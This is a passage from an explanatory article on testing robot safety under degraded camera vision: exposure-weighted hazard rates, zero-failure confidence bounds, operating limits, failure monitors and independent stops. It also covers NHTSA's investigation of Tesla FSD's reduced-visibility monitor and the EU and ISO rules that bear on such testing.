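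A sweep should include the harmless scenes at every severity level, so that the false-stop rate can be plotted beside the hazard rate. A separate monitor should also be tested for both missed hazards and false alarms; the one in *WAtcher* (2026) detected 94 of 100 hazards and raised 10 false alarms in 200 safe cases. Stopping in a harmless scene is a mistake when the images are clean or slightly blurred, but it may be the right decision under heavy blur, because a robot that can't tell a spoon from a knife can't know that the scene is harmless. Showing people the same blurred images is one way to distinguish these cases. If they can reliably identify the spoon, the robot should have been able to continue.

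## Deciding where a robot may operate

A hazard curve shows how often unsafe events happen at each severity, but a severity that is common at one site may be almost unknown at another. To estimate the rate for a particular site, an engineer multiplies the hazard rate at each severity, H(s), by the exposure, E(s), which is the share of the robot's episodes that take place at that severity, and adds up the results:

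total hazard rate = Σₛ E(s) × H(s).

In this invented example, a wheeled robot carries parts across a yard between two factory buildings. An episode is one trip.

| Visibility | Exposure (%) | Hazard rate (%) | Contribution to total (%) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 47% |
| Mild | 8 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 13% |
| Moderate | 1.9 | 3 | 0.057 | 30% |
| Severe | 0.1 | 20 | 0.020 | 10% |
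| All | 100 | – | 0.191 | 100% |

At 100 trips a day, a rate of 0.19% means an unsafe event about every five days. A trip in severe visibility is 200 times as dangerous as one in clean conditions, but such trips are so rare that they account for only a tenth of unsafe events. Trips in moderate visibility account for three times as many.

The verdict on the same robot can change with the site. Suppose the factory accepts a total of at most 0.2%.

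| Exposure (%) | Clean | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total hazard rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original yard | 90 | 8 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Covered yard | 97 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Foggier yard | 89.1 | 8 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.37 |

The foggier yard differs from the original in fewer than one trip in a hundred, but its total is almost twice as high and well over the limit.

The sum also shows how much the factory would gain by keeping the robot indoors in bad weather. In the original yard, cancelling trips in severe visibility lowers the total to 0.17%, and also cancelling trips in moderate visibility lowers it to 0.11%. Restricting trips by visibility cannot bring the total much below 0.09%, because that much comes from trips with clean images.

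### Measuring exposure

A robot's logs already contain much of the information about its exposure to degraded vision. The robot's turning speed and the camera's exposure time determine the length of motion blur. Long exposure times and strong signal amplification indicate darkness. A mark that stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves is probably dirt on the lens. To gauge fog, an engineer can measure the contrast of a painted sign at a known distance.

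The exposure figures have to measure severity the same way the hazard test did. If the test kept one severity for the whole episode, each logged trip needs a single severity, and the cautious choice is the worst one that lasted long enough to affect an action. The logs should also cover a full year, since a robot tested in June may not encounter fog until November. If staff already keep the robot inside on foggy days, the logs will understate how much fog it would encounter if they stopped doing so.

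The frequency of rare conditions is the hardest to estimate. If 2 of 2,000 logged trips had severe visibility, the exposure is 0.1%, but its 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 0.36%. The contribution of severe visibility could therefore be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.07%. The true range is wider, because fog comes in spells and the two trips may have been on the same morning.

### What a test without accidents proves

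Hazard rates are often so low that a test records no unsafe events at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 episodes and no unsafe event, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe events is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes, again with no unsafe event. A single unsafe event among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

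If the factory robot made 300 clean trips without an unsafe event, clean conditions could still contribute up to 0.9% to the total, over four times the estimate of 0.19%. The same result in severe visibility would limit that condition's contribution to 0.001%, because the robot meets it so rarely. The total is most precise when the number of episodes at each severity is proportional to E(s) × √(H(s)(1 − H(s))). In the example, 78% of the episodes would then be clean and only 1% severe. Even with 10,000 episodes divided this way, the estimated total is uncertain by about 0.07 percentage points either way, compared with 0.11 for an equal split. Finding the severity at which the robot becomes unsafe requires more episodes at the higher levels.

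The sum leaves out the added risk from faults that occur together. Sobolewski and colleagues found pairs of faults that did far more harm than their separate effects suggested, so a common combination needs its own row, with its own exposure and hazard rate. Multiplying the separate exposures won't give the combined one. If fog is present on 2% of trips and darkness on 10%, the product is 0.2%, but if fog forms mostly at night, the true figure could be close to 2%.

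Untested conditions also need a row. Suppose that 0.5% of logged trips match none of the tested conditions. If those trips are as dangerous as trips in severe visibility, they add 0.1 percentage points to the sum, which puts the factory robot well over its limit. The sum cannot include a hazard that appears in neither the logs nor the tests, such as a newly installed mirror.

### From the curve to an operating limit

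The decision starts with an acceptable rate of unsafe events, fixed before anyone sees the results. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), provides standard terms for this. An *acceptance criterion* expresses the absence of unreasonable risk, for example as a maximum number of incidents per hour. A *validation target* is a value used to argue that the criterion is met. If the criterion is at most one unsafe event per 1,000 episodes, a suitable target would be 3,000 episodes without one.

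ISO (2022) defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a spilled drink and a crushed hand need separate limits. Setting a limit for each condition as well as for the total is also wise. The original yard passes at 0.19% overall, but in severe visibility the robot has an unsafe event on one trip in five, which puts anyone crossing the yard at risk.

The next step is to determine the threshold severity. In another hypothetical test, the tester accepts a hazard rate of at most 1% at any blur length and runs 1,000 episodes at each of four lengths.

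| Motion blur (pixels) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe events | 1 | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| Observed hazard rate (%) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Upper 95% bound (%) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The observed hazard rate passes 1% just above 8 pixels, but the tester can be confident that it stays below 1% only up to 6 pixels, so 6 is the safer limit. If the rate falls again at high severity because the robot can no longer grasp anything, the limit should still be based on where the rate first crosses 1%. Otherwise a robot in thickening fog would pass through the most dangerous range before reaching the second permitted one.

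The margin allows for the test's shortcomings, such as a filter milder than the real fault. If trials on the real robot put its threshold 20% below the simulated one, the limit falls from 6 pixels to 4.8. A robot whose camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and an exposure time of 1/50 second could then turn at no more than 0.4 radians per second. The permitted conditions should be stated in quantities such as speed and exposure time, because a robot can check these but has no way of telling whether it is at "level 2". In ISO 21448, a driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which it is designed to function, which can include the vehicle's own speed as well as the weather.

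The engineer also has to decide what the robot does when it leaves those conditions, and test that response like any other behaviour.

| Response | When it helps | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Motion blur, or too little time to react | Whether the hazard rate really falls at the lower speed |
| Stop | The robot can safely stay where it is | Where it stops, and what it is holding |
| Switch sensor | The fault affects only one sensor | The hazard rate with the other sensor in the same conditions |
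| Ask a person | Someone is available and has time to act | The delay, and whether that person can see any better |

Stopping can create a new hazard, as when an arm freezes while holding a pan of hot oil or a car halts in a fast lane. ISO 21448 uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach to reduce risk when it can't complete a trip.

### Testing the monitor

All of these responses require a way to detect that conditions have become too bad. A *monitor* is a program that estimates severity, or the risk of failure, and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a limit. It can miss a dangerous condition or raise a false alarm in an acceptable one, and the tester should measure how often it makes each error at every severity.

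Suppose the factory robot has a monitor meant to stop it when visibility is moderately or severely degraded. For simplicity, assume that every alarm comes in time and that stopping is harmless.

| Visibility | Trips on which the monitor raises an alarm (%) | Unsafe events that remain, as a share of all trips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.089 |
| Mild | 5 | 0.023 |
| Moderate | 70 | 0.017 |
| Severe | 90 | 0.002 |
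| All | 2.7 | 0.131 |

The monitor cuts the total hazard rate by about a third. Although it rarely raises an alarm in good conditions, almost half of its alarms are false, because good conditions are so common. A lower alarm limit might catch 85% of moderate trips but also stop 5% of clean ones. Over 10,000 trips, this would prevent about one more unsafe event and cause 360 more false stops. Staff who have to restart the robot that often may well switch the monitor off.

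The table also assumes that, within each row, the monitor is as likely to miss a dangerous trip as a harmless one. That is optimistic if the monitor and the policy use the same images, since fog that makes one fail may make the other fail too. In the worst case, every unsafe event in moderate visibility occurs on the 30% of trips the monitor misses, so the monitor prevents none of them. The tester should therefore run the monitor and the policy together and count the unsafe events that had no timely alarm.

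A monitor may also work only for the problem it was trained on. Sobolewski and colleagues used their failure predictor as a monitor for OpenVLA and scored it by AUC, the probability that it gives a failed episode a higher risk than a successful one, where guessing scores 0.5. With corrupted images, the monitor scored 0.92 to 0.93 throughout the episode. With clean images, it scored between 0.49 and 0.72, varying widely between training runs. Assigning each combination of corruptions its average failure rate scored 0.86 on the corrupted episodes, so most of the monitor's success there could come from recognising which faults are present. Such a monitor is useful for enforcing a visibility limit but provides little protection against failures in good visibility. It predicts task failure, so it would need separate testing on unsafe events.

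### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a monitor that may have failed to raise alarms on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software drives a car under a human driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a monitor to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as the monitor's failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

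NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, describes the upgrade as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions such as glare or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. A warning that late should count as a missed alarm in any test. Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

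Nine crashes can't be turned into a hazard rate because nobody has published how far the cars drove with FSD in fog or glare. The count may also be too low, because NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026, the regulator asked Tesla for much of the evidence that an engineer would want from a hazard sweep. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers:

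- the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility range or fog density where Tesla knows it
- the delays between a visibility problem appearing, the system recognising it, the driver receiving an alert and the system disengaging
- the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and missed alarms, along with its alarm limit
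- whether changes made to reduce false braking led to more missed detections
- monthly mileage in each driving mode.

The mileage helps estimate exposure, but the request doesn't break it down by visibility. The letter also doesn't require Tesla to run a sweep. If Tesla hasn't measured detection in fog, it may supply comparable data or explain how it expects performance in fog to differ from performance in clear conditions.

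In the letter, NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asked too whether Elon Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions" is consistent with the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities. Both questions concern what drivers are told, which matters because an operating limit gives little protection if the person who has to take over doesn't know it exists.

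Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the one about false braking. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the inquiry.

### Stops that do not depend on the model

A monitor can miss the same fog as the policy, so a robot that can injure people also needs protection that works when both are wrong. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues for separating safety from the AI model's decisions. His examples are a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. A pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts power to the wheels also provides this protection, because it works equally well whether the camera is clean or covered in mud.

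A moving no-entry zone needs a sensor to find the person, and if that sensor is a camera, the sweep should test it too. A laser scanner avoids motion blur but can perform poorly in thick fog. Physical barriers can't stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia, one of the requests in RoboSpoof, because none of the movements involved is dangerous in itself. To prevent hazards like that, either the robot has to recognise what it is holding or people have to keep the dangerous objects out of its reach.

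The benefit of a second layer depends on whether both layers fail in the same situations. If the monitor misses 10% of dangerous situations and the independent stop fails in 1%, both fail in 0.1% only if their failures are unrelated. A tester can check this by triggering the stop in the same fog, darkness and dirt in which the monitor fails.

### What the rules ask for

The main rules that affect these decisions require manufacturers to control the risk, but none prescribes a severity sweep or any other specific way to show that the risk is controlled.

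ISO 21448 comes closest to the subject. It deals with hazards that arise when no component has failed, such as when a camera works as designed but can't make out a pedestrian in glare. Its introduction lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input as a possible cause. A companion series, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics. To check a vehicle, ISO suggests simulation, track tests and deliberately introducing *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour. A severity sweep is a natural way to introduce these conditions at several strengths. But ISO 21448 is guidance and doesn't by itself require anyone to run a sweep. It applies only to series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds, so it doesn't cover robot arms or warehouse robots. ISO also lists it as due for revision.

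In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It does not specify which corruptions or severity levels to test, or set a pass mark. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

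However, Article 15 will not apply directly to most industrial robots. In July 2026, the European Union changed the AI Act to leave most of the requirements for certain products to the laws on those products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that these products now include machinery. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15, and the added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

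The Machinery Regulation replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it will be the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people. Its general health and safety requirements apply from that date, but the AI-specific requirements will come later. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

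The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera system that only checks finished parts for scratches would normally fall outside the definition. One that stops a robot arm when a hand comes near would fall inside it, and its manufacturer will have to show that it is robust. Whether the evidence must include tests at several levels of fog or dirt depends on how the Commission words the new requirements and on the standards that follow.
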